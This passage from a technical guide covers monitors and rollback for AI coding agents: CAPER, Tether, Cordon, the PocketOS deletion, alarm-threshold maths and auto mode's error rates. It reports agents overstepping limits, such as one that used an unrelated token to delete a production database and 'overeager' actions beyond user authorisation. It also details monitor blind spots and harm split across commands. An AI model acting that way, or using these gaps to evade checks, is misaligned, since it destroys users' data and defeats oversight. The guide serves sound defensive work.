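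The comparison with auto mode is better controlled. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not their results. Replacing that classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code, with the same agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge in both cases, reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%. This is good evidence that a judge needs to see effects when a tool hides them. The comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers replaced the classifier's model.

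The two designs can be combined. An independent judge can check each command while the changes are still staged, and the user can review the remaining changes before the final commit. If a builder can implement only one of these checks, the independent judge is the better choice for an agent that runs unattended, because nobody will be there to review the changes promptly.

### Formal rules instead of a model

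Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, also runs each command in a disposable layer, but it uses fixed rules to decide whether to commit the result. In the main example, which has three steps, a company allows its agent to upload status reports to `api.github.com`, but the company's inventory, `servers.csv`, must not leave the machine.

1. The agent uploads `report.txt` with `curl`. Tether's recording shows that `curl` opened and read the file, connected to the site and sent data. Tether translates these system calls into one action, "upload `report.txt` to `api.github.com`". The file has the label "public", so the rules allow the upload.
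2. The agent copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`. Tether infers a copy and allows it, but `report.txt` now gets the label "sensitive".
3. The agent runs exactly the same `curl` command as before. This time the rules refuse the upload.

A command filter would have to treat the first and third steps alike. Tether would also catch the upload if the agent passed the data through several temporary files, because the label follows every copy. The agent stays unlabelled because `cp` never returned the contents to it, which avoids some of the label creep described earlier.

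Tether can't track exactly how data moves inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as influenced by the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved seven properties of them. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machine. The proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into actions correctly, so the researchers tested the translation separately by having an agent attack Tether. They fixed the gaps it found, such as one involving hard links, and the attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

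Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks in replays of recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless sessions from MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% of those from LinuxArena. Of the 74 false positives, 50 came from changes to protected files, such as `/etc/passwd`, that the task hadn't asked for and that some users would want to know about.

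A session was in scope only if every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can model, which excludes background processes and database queries. Also out of scope were sessions that couldn't be replayed and attacks that break no rule about files or data flow, such as inserting a malicious line into source code that the agent is allowed to edit. A stricter policy can block all background processes and database connections, but it would also stop legitimate work that needs them.

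The researchers had also revised the rules after running them on benchmark sessions, so new tasks would probably produce more errors. Auto mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When given Tether's rules as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless sessions. On LinuxArena alone, auto mode with these rules missed two of 145 attacks and had a lower false positive rate than Tether, 1.7% against 5.0%.

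Rules work better for secrets and protected folders, where the same action should always get the same decision. They work poorly for overwritten source files, because only the user's request shows whether they wanted the change. A tripwire could apply the rules first and send whatever they allow to a model like CAPER's judge.

### Commands that don't fit the procedure

CAPER, Tether and `try` keep the result of the run they inspected, so an approved command doesn't have to run again on the real files. A harness that tests a command in a sandbox and then repeats it outside loses this protection, because the program may behave differently the second time. For example, a script that deletes files older than 30 days may delete nothing today and a whole archive next month. If the agent runs the script again, the judge gets a new report, but if the user has scheduled it, nobody checks the later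 runs. Malicious code can also detect the sandbox and hold back its harmful actions until it runs outside.

**Harm can be split over several commands.** An agent might move a photo folder into `/tmp` with one command and empty `/tmp` with another, and both could pass as tidying. In Hu and colleagues' tests, harm that built up over several steps occurred in 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs and 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's, again excluding runs where the model failed. CAPER's judge can read the earlier conversation, but each report covers only one command, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who splits up the harm on purpose. A tripwire can also periodically compare the files with the session's first snapshot, which would show that the photos were missing however many commands it took to remove them.

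**Long-running services.** A development server runs until someone stops it, so there is no final state to judge. CAPER sets a time limit for each command. Its snapshots contain files but not running programs, so blocking a later command would also end any server the agent had started in the container. Tether pauses background processes that outlive a command and resumes or ends them after the decision, but it stops recording when the main command exits. It is simpler to start services in a separate, approved step and then watch them with the kernel hooks of an ordinary tripwire.

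With the network off, an agent can't install a package. CAPER suggests allowing access to package registries, because whatever the agent downloads stays in the container and a rollback removes it. For other sites, it suggests a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. But a program that receives a placeholder may fail or take a different path, and the report on the run would then describe something that would never have happened in normal use.

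Tether's proxy instead holds each request, checks it against everything the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops it. The program gets a real reply, but the prototype can read encrypted traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests. If a deployment script uploads a new version of a website and then deletes the source code, Tether could allow the upload and reject the deletion. The source code would be safe, but the new version would already be online.

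## Effects that a local rollback cannot reverse

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine cannot take down a website that is already online. A tripwire's options for handling an effect outside the machine depend on whether someone can delay, reverse or make up for that effect.

### Four kinds of effect

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved the whole of that state, the person undoing the change must have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A tripwire's builder can sort effects into four kinds:

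- **Restorable locally.** The machine has everything it needs to reverse the change. An example is a deleted file in a folder that a snapshot covers.
- **Delayable.** The action can wait until someone has checked it, as with an email, a public post or a bank transfer. After its release it becomes compensable or irreversible.
- **Compensable.** A second action leads to an acceptable state, but not to the original one. Cancelling a hotel booking may cost a fee, for example.
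- **Irreversible.** No later action repairs the harm. A stranger who has read a customer's medical record can't unread it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if a second action can return the world exactly to its earlier state, and compensable if the best available second action can only reach a state the user accepts. Compensation comes from the saga, a 1987 database technique for long transactions that pairs each step with a compensating step. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail, because it is a separate operation with its own permissions and errors.

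Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through 20 servers. They rated 333 as changing nothing and 115 of the other 203 (57%) as irreversible. These are draft ratings made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI suggestions, he rated 67 as harder to undo than in the draft and six as easier, so the draft may understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo.

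The harm from leaked passwords can be partly undone. In October 2026, attackers broke into the cloud hosting company Railway. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) report in *Incident Report* that the attackers obtained and decrypted some of the settings that customers stored there, in at most about 100,000 workspaces. Such settings often include passwords. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warned users of the database service Prisma that creating a new connection string doesn't disable the old one, so they had to replace the leaked credential completely. Replacing it makes the stolen copy useless, but can't recall any data the thief has already read with it.

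### The PocketOS deletion

Six months earlier, on 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted a database hosted on Railway that belonged to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume.

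The agent needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used `curl` to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

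The volume's backups disappeared with it because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored the newest copy that Crane could still use, which was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars.

Railway later recovered the data. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the data was restored 30 minutes after their first direct contact, which came about two days after the deletion. For those two days the deletion was irreversible for Crane, although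 Railway could have restored the data at any time. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the earlier state existed but Crane had no permission to write it back.

Customers could not have relied on this recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website.

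### Which local sensors could have caught it

Abdelwahab says that the token was stored on the user's own machine, so a tripwire there would have had some chances to intervene.

| Sensor or protection | What it would have recorded | Could it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| File hook | The agent opening the file with the token | Yes, if a rule covered that file |
| Process-start hook | `curl` and its arguments, including `volumeDelete` | Yes, if a rule matched that word |
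| Connection hook | An encrypted connection to Railway | Only by blocking all traffic to Railway |
| Decrypting proxy | The complete request | Yes |
| Deletion counter | Nothing | No |
| Snapshot or staging layer | No change to any project file | No |

The file rule would probably have failed because Crane thought the token could only manage domains, and people don't usually protect a file they consider harmless. Before each session, a tripwire could search the disk for text that looks like an access token and protect every file containing it. This would also block files with expired keys or dummy keys for tests, so the user would need a quick way to unblock them.

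A rule on the arguments would have worked only because the agent wrote the whole request on the command line. If it had put the same request in a Python script, the process-start event would have contained just the script's name.

A proxy can catch the request in both cases if it reads the body. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which requests to list volumes and to delete one go to the same web address, so a rule that checks only addresses can't tell them apart. The proxy should therefore hold any request whose body contains an operation such as "delete" or "wipe", and ask the user before sending it. It should also tell the user which environment the volume belongs to, since the name alone would have misled a person as easily as the agent.

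### Holding outward actions in an outbox

Some harm is visible only across several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads log files that happen to contain an access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the team's Slack channel. Each step is normal, but the message may pass on the key.

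Their system, Cordon, treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. **Local changes go into shadow state.** As in YoloFS, the agent's later commands read the changed files, while the real ones stay as they were.
2. **Outward actions go into an outbox.** Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that influenced the content, and an idempotency key, which is an ID that lets a server recognise a repeated request.
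3. **Cordon validates the task as a whole.** Its rules forbid, for instance, sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination. The Slack message would break this rule even if the summary had reworded the log, because Cordon tracks where the summary came from.
4. **Cordon commits or aborts.** If the task passes, Cordon moves the changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages. It can also hold one action until a person approves it.

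Before a commit, Cordon saves a list of the planned changes on disk so it can finish or reverse the local part after a crash. If a message may already have gone out, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, somebody has to find out whether the message was sent.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each use several tools and lead to a harmful effect. An agent without protection did the harm in all 45, while Cordon intercepted every one before the commit. They also tested adapters they had written to imitate existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters. These stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm.

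The design of the comparison favours Cordon. Its developers built the workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of harm that appear at the level of a whole task, which is what Cordon checks. The adapters are the developers' own imitations of other products, so the actual products may do better. And because every workflow was harmful, a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. Two separate benchmarks of harmless tasks partly address this last problem. The agent solved 90.0% of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and all of them either way on the other. The evaluation still lacks a test on dangerous tasks designed by someone else.

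Cordon can quickly undo changes to local files, but it can't undo a message that has already been sent. Its rollback of local files took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials of five scripted failures, because it only has to discard the shadow state. The agent could continue correctly after every trial. Resetting the project with Git and deleting untracked files took 21.74 milliseconds and worked in only 12 trials, because Git didn't restore some file permissions.

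The main drawback is delay. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Cordon also copies the working folder before it runs a command, so large projects start slowly.

Holding an action in an outbox works when the agent doesn't need the result. But an agent booking a trip may need the confirmed flight times before it can choose a hotel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes bookings immediately and cancels them in reverse order if a later step fails, which may leave the user with a cancellation fee. It holds the confirmation email until the end and reports to the agent only that the message is queued.

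The Atomix paper compares several methods in 500 trials in which an email should not have been sent, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had dropped the plan. Without protection, all 500 emails went out. A method that relies on compensation let 400 through, and one that restores a checkpoint and tries again let 200 through. Atomix held back all 500, and in a separate set of trials it delivered all 500 valid emails. But when the email tool was deliberately given the wrong class, 300 invalid emails were sent. Atomix therefore depends on someone classifying each tool correctly, and it can't protect against a call that bypasses it. It also can't guarantee that several held messages go out together, so if the second fails after the first has gone, the first stays sent.

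Cordon would probably have stopped the PocketOS request, since its sandbox gives commands no network access by default. It might not have if Crane had allowed Railway's address so that the agent could deploy code, because Cordon's proxy uses a list of permitted hosts and the deletion request went to a host that would have been on it.

### When a restore repeats a payment

A local rollback can also add to the external damage. In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks it to send $500 to Bob:

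1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a random reference ID and sends the bank the payment order. The bank pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob runs to confirm the receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent no longer has any record of having paid.
5. The agent makes the payment again with a new random ID. The bank has never received this ID, treats the order as new and pays Bob another $500.

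Banks and payment services use such IDs to catch repeated orders, but this works only if the caller sends the same ID again. A language model that restarts from a checkpoint generates a new request, which may differ from the old one. Bob could crash the agent on purpose and collect another $500 each time.

The researchers reproduced this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten trials of one scenario with one model don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show that the restore caused the duplicates.

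Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data with a single-use token, and the agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion and tells it to delete someone else's data with the same token. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but it failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

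Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, at least 45 in total. LangGraph can rerun tools when it resumes a task, CrewAI has resent emails, and retries in n8n have caused duplicate charges. Some reports concern other faults, such as Cursor's undo reverting the work of unrelated agents, so the count shows that trouble with side effects is common, but not how often a restore repeats a payment. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that an external action happens exactly once.

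The proposed remedy is a proxy that records every irreversible action in a log kept outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same meaning as an earlier one, the proxy returns the old reply without contacting the bank. If the request differs in substance, for instance in the recipient, the proxy blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If the request relies on an approval that has already been used, the proxy warns the agent.

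Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this. The comparison will sometimes be hard, because a user may want to pay Bob $500 twice. If the proxy mistakes the second request for a repeat of the first, it could report a payment that never took place. For payments, it would be safer to ask the user whenever a request after a restore resembles one in the log.

### Protection at the far end

A provider can make some deletions restorable by delaying them. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The provider has to store the data for two more days, during which the volume is "effectively frozen" for the user, according to a reply in the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. According to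 a reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026), Railway emails the account owner a link for restoring the volume, so somebody should read that mailbox even at weekends, and the agent should not be able to open it.

Delayed deletion of a volume doesn't protect the contents of a database that is still running. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a Railway customer had lost a business's bookings and financial records to one SQL command and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that Railway could restore deleted volumes but couldn't reverse a command run inside a working database. The customer had no backups switched on.

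A database transaction can reverse a destructive command if the agent hasn't committed it. The harness has to open the transaction before the agent's first change and keep it open until someone has checked the result. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool for changing an SQLite database committed each change before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` could not undo it. An open transaction holds locks that can block other queries, so it can stay open for a check that takes a few seconds, but not for a review the next morning.

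A harness can instead save the old values and write them back later, but only if the row still contains what the agent wrote. This restored the data in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. When someone else had changed the row in the meantime, the condition failed and the newer value stayed in place.

Point-in-time recovery is the usual way to undo changes that the agent has already committed. The database keeps a full copy and a log of every later change, and a restore replays the log up to a moment just before the mistake. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a command that does this for PostgreSQL and puts the result in a separate database, leaving the damaged one unchanged. A month later, Railway's *Changelog #0310* (2026) announced general availability for MySQL. The user pays for the stored log and, during the recovery, for a second database. Most of the work comes after the restore.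 If the agent dropped a table at 14:00 and somebody restores the 13:59 state at 16:00, the restored copy lacks two hours of other people's changes, which someone has to copy over from the damaged database.

All of this depends on one provider and usually on one account. A backup under separate credentials protects against an agent that holds a powerful token, and a backup with another company also protects against mistakes by the provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion in assets that would have lost all its data at Google Cloud without a third-party backup. Copies in several Google regions didn't help, because the deletion removed them too.

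Backup credentials must not be on any machine where the agent works. For example, the backup account can fetch the data itself with read-only access. With daily copies, a restore loses up to 24 hours of changes. Thirty full copies of a 500 GB database take up 15 TB, though storing only the differences takes much less space. Each copy is also another place confidential data can leak from. How long to keep copies depends on how late people notice damage. Railway's *Backups* page lists a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days, so someone who discovers a loss after ten days can at best restore a weekly copy.

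Idempotency keys prevent the second $500 payment if they survive the restore. The harness, not the model, should create the key when the user first requests the payment and store it in a log that is not part of any checkpoint. After a restore, the harness attaches the same key to the new request, and the bank returns the result of the first payment. If the recipient or amount has changed, the bank should refuse the request.

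*Agent libOS* (2026) traces this approach to RIFL, a system that combines stable request IDs with lasting records of completed requests. The server has to keep those records, because a client can't make up for a server that doesn't recognise repeated keys. With such a server, the harness has to check whether the payment went through before retrying, and ask the user if it can't find out. Each tool also needs extra code. Atomix takes about 17 lines per tool to declare its key, its class and the data it touches. That is manageable for a dozen tools, but the declarations don't cover requests that an agent writes itself with `curl`.

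## Setting thresholds and testing for false positives

Lowering a tripwire's threshold catches more destructive commands but also stops more legitimate ones. Because destructive commands are rare, even a monitor with a low error rate can stop far more legitimate commands than destructive ones.

### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease (this share is called the base rate), and the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

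For a tripwire, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(destructive | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of commands that are destructive, d is the share of those that the monitor stops, and f is the share of harmless commands that it stops by mistake. Suppose that 1 command in 10,000 is destructive and that the monitor matches CAPER's rates on small test projects, 84.3% detection and 1.0% false positives. In 10,000 commands, it will stop an average of 0.843 destructive commands and 100 harmless ones. That is about 119 false stops for each correct one, so about 0.8% of its stops are correct.

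The ratio of false stops to true ones depends heavily on the base rate of destructive commands, which nobody has measured for agents. If 1 command in 1,000 is destructive, the ratio falls to 12. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it comes from one mistake in 102 harmless tasks. *Shall We Approve?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.3%, which means between 24 and 630 false stops for each true one at the base rate assumed earlier.

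Better detection hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every destructive command would make 100 false stops for each true one. Axelsson found the same problem in a hypothetical office network with two intrusions a day and a million log records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Axelsson argues, from studies of people who run power stations and paper mills, that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. In the agent example, keeping false stops down to even half of the total would mean wrongly stopping only about 1 in 12,000 harmless commands.

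If an agent runs 200 harmless commands in one session and each has a 1% chance of a false stop, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. This assumes that a false stop on one command doesn't change the chance of one on the next, but agents often repeat commands. If the 200 commands are 20 different ones run ten times each, and the monitor always treats the same command the same way, the chance falls to 18%. The average is still two false stops per session, so sessions with any false stops have about 11 each. Repeated mistakes are easier to fix, because one exception can remove ten false stops.

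### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is destructive, C the cost of stopping it wrongly and D the damage that a stop would avert. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and letting the action continue has an expected cost of pD. Stopping is therefore better when pD > (1 − p)C, which simplifies to

p > C / (C + D)

The same rule can determine whether to warn, pause or kill. Suppose a destructive command would destroy eight hours (480 minutes) of the user's work. A warning takes six seconds to read but prevents only a tenth of the damage on average, because the user is often away. A pause wastes two minutes if the command was harmless and prevents nine-tenths of the damage if it was destructive, since someone will occasionally resume a destructive command by mistake. A kill prevents all the damage but wastes half an hour of computation if the command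 was harmless.

| Response | Cost if wrong (minutes) | Damage averted (minutes) | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.1 | 48 | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Pause | 2 | 432 | 0.5% to 37% |
| Kill | 30 | 480 | Above 37% |

A stronger response is worthwhile when the extra damage it is expected to prevent outweighs the extra time it is expected to waste. Killing a command wastes 28 minutes more than pausing it if the alarm is false, and saves 48 minutes more if the alarm is real. Killing is therefore better when p, the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds 28/(28 + 48), or 37%. In the earlier example, that chance was 0.8%, so with these figures the tripwire should pause the command but not kill it.

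If the harness can restore a wrongly killed program from a recent checkpoint, the mistake might waste 3 minutes instead of 30. That is only one minute more than a pause would waste, so the threshold for killing falls from 37% to 2%.

But rollback also reduces D if it covers the files at risk. If the user can restore them in ten minutes, a two-minute pause saves at most ten minutes and is worthwhile only when p is above 17%. The threshold can therefore be higher for deletions in a folder that a snapshot covers, but it should stay low for uploads, which a rollback can't reverse.

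The rule needs a realistic value of p, and a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) asked several fairly small models to propose changes to simulated infrastructure and state their confidence. The models put 87% of their proposals in the top tenth of the scale, and their confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones little better than chance. A separate judge may do better, but the builder should check how often its alarms are real and correct that figure for the expected base rate.

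### The trade between delay and false alarms

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. A tripwire that counts deletions can also wait for more evidence, but the agent keeps deleting files in the meantime.

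Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this trade. Its standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score W. After each observation x, here the number of deletions in the last second, it updates the score:

W ← max(0, W + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

p₀(x) is the probability of that observation during normal work, and p₁(x) is its probability during a wipe. Evidence of a wipe raises the score and evidence of normal work lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold h. As *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains, setting h to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms.

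The mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any such detector can be. When false alarms are rare, the delay is at least roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where I is the average information that each observation provides once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition, which is that the detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence and receives I units at a time. CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work.

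Suppose an agent normally deletes 0.5 files a second at random moments, and a faulty script raises this to 5. For random events like these, the information gained per second is

I = 5 ln(5/0.5) − (5 − 0.5) ≈ 7.0

If the user accepts one false alarm in 30 days, γ is 2,592,000 seconds and ln γ is 14.8. The delay is about 2.1 seconds (14.8/7.0), and the script deletes about 11 files in that time. A second with no deletions lowers the score by 4.5 and a second with five raises it by 7.0, so a monitor that updates once a second would fire after the third second of the faulty script.

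The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 0.3 seconds. Small changes in speed take much longer to detect. If the script deletes one file a second instead of five, I falls to 0.19 and the delay rises to 76 seconds.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes normal deletions arrive independently and at a steady rate. Nine deletions in one second set off the alarm. Under that assumption, this would happen about once in nine years, but a harmless `rm` of nine old log files does it in milliseconds. The real interval between false alarms could easily be an hour instead of 30 days. It helps to count only unrecoverable files, as the sliding-window score does, and to choose the threshold from recordings of real sessions. The formula is still useful for estimating how much delay a stricter threshold will add.

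### Auto mode's error rates

Claude Code's auto mode shows how Anthropic set this trade-off in a widely used product. A fast model check gives a yes-or-no answer on each action that needs review, and a slower check with written reasoning examines only the actions the fast one flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user authorised.

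The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. Adding the slower check reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If 1 call in 10,000 is dangerous, the slower check prevents about 8,100 false blocks per 100,000 calls and lets through about one more dangerous action. Adding it is worthwhile unless a missed action does more harm than about 7,800 false blocks. At ten seconds per false block, that is about 22 hours of work, so the slower check is reasonable for ordinary coding but not for a live database.

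A false block does little harm because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

The 17% miss rate is less certain than the 0.4%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server. A stricter threshold for destructiveness wouldn't fix these mistakes.

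The usual alternative is to ask the user, and users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a later Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers were each shown a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline is still a good reason not to rely on frequent warnings.

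Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse figures. The test consisted of 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many left it unclear which items the agent could touch, and items that belonged to other people had similar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones.

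Part of the reason is that auto mode doesn't send file edits inside the project to its classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were such edits, and 51 of those were unauthorised. The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones.

The test environment probably exaggerated the problem with file edits. It kept the lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so an agent that couldn't find the proper command could edit the list instead. On a real cluster, editing a local list wouldn't normally cancel anyone's job. But the 70.3% doesn't depend on those edits, and it shows that the classifier often failed to identify which targets the user meant. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose borderline requests. Auto mode has also changed since their test in early 2026.

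### A test procedure

To find false positives, testers should record harmless sessions from the people who will use the tripwire, including builds, package installations and large cleanups. They should then run the same commands again from a copy of the original files, with the tripwire on. Invented sessions may leave out the habits that cause false alarms. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) made this criticism of a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers had generated the background traffic artificially and published little evidence that it resembled real traffic.

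A small test can't confirm a very low false-positive rate. If a monitor makes no false stops in *n* independent commands, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1 in 12,000, a tester needs 36,000 commands without a false stop, or 180 sessions of 200 commands. Commands within a session are often alike, so in practice the tester needs more. Ji and colleagues allowed for this by treating all the actions from one request as a group when they calculated their confidence intervals.

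A replay also can't show how an agent would react to a false stop, because the remaining commands were recorded without one. The tester should run some of the tasks again with a live agent and the tripwires on, and check whether the agent finishes them.

**Each planted destructive case needs a safe counterpart**, as in CAPER's tests. CAPER's developers ran every tool in their pairs to confirm that the dangerous version did the damage and the safe one didn't.

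Testing a monitor on pairs of similar cases, one safe and one unsafe, shows whether it achieves high detection by blocking almost everything. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* used such pairs to test checks on database changes that an agent had planned using possibly outdated information. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot. The snapshot's version number goes up whether someone adds an audit note or the snapshot fails validation, but publishing is still safe only in the first case.

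One check blocked any write if the version number had changed since the agent read it. It prevented all the unsafe writes in the main scripted test but also blocked 80% of the harmless cases. Another check tested the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether validation had passed. It prevented the same unsafe writes and blocked none of the harmless cases, but it missed all five extra hazards that its conditions didn't cover. To find such gaps, someone other than the tripwire's developer should write some of the test cases and keep them secret until the final test.

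The planted cases should vary in speed and size to test different parts of the tripwire. They could include a fast wipe, a slow deletion of 50 photos per command, and a single overwritten thesis.

A test should measure how many files were lost as well as whether the tripwire detected the wipe, because one tripwire may stop a wipe after 11 files and another after 2,000. The tester should compare the files with the original copy after the stop, to measure how quickly the tripwire reacted, and again after the restore, to measure what the user would actually lose. The results should include the worst case along with the median, because one disastrous run among many good ones barely changes the median.

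A false-positive rate should be reported with its denominator, because the rate's meaning depends on what is being counted. McHugh argues that the right unit is the information on which the detector bases each decision. That unit is a single command for a monitor that judges commands one at a time, and a ten-second window for one that adds up deletions over ten seconds.

The number of false alarms per day is useful for estimating a user's workload, but it depends on how busy the agent is. An agent that works ten times as fast will cause about ten times as many false alarms per day with the same detector. McHugh points out that a tester could change the daily figure by altering the timestamps in the test data. A daily rate should therefore be reported with the number of commands per day.

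### Why published rates can't be ranked

| Monitor and source | False-positive rate | What the rate counts | Harmless work in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPER, *Shall We Approve?* | 1.0% | Tasks | Tiny projects with one routine request |
| Tether, Sistla and colleagues | 2.3% and 5.0% | Whole sessions | System administration and software engineering |
| ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues | 24% | Short work sessions | Permitted actions, many of them close to a violation |
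| Auto mode, Anthropic | 0.4% | Tool calls | Employees' ordinary work |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | 19.8% | Actions that change something | Ambiguous administrative requests |

Auto mode's 0.4% is a share of tool calls and Tether's 5.0% is a share of sessions, so which monitor looks better depends on session length. If false blocks are independent, a rate of 0.4% per call means that 11% of 30-call sessions will have at least one false block, compared with 4% of 10-call sessions.

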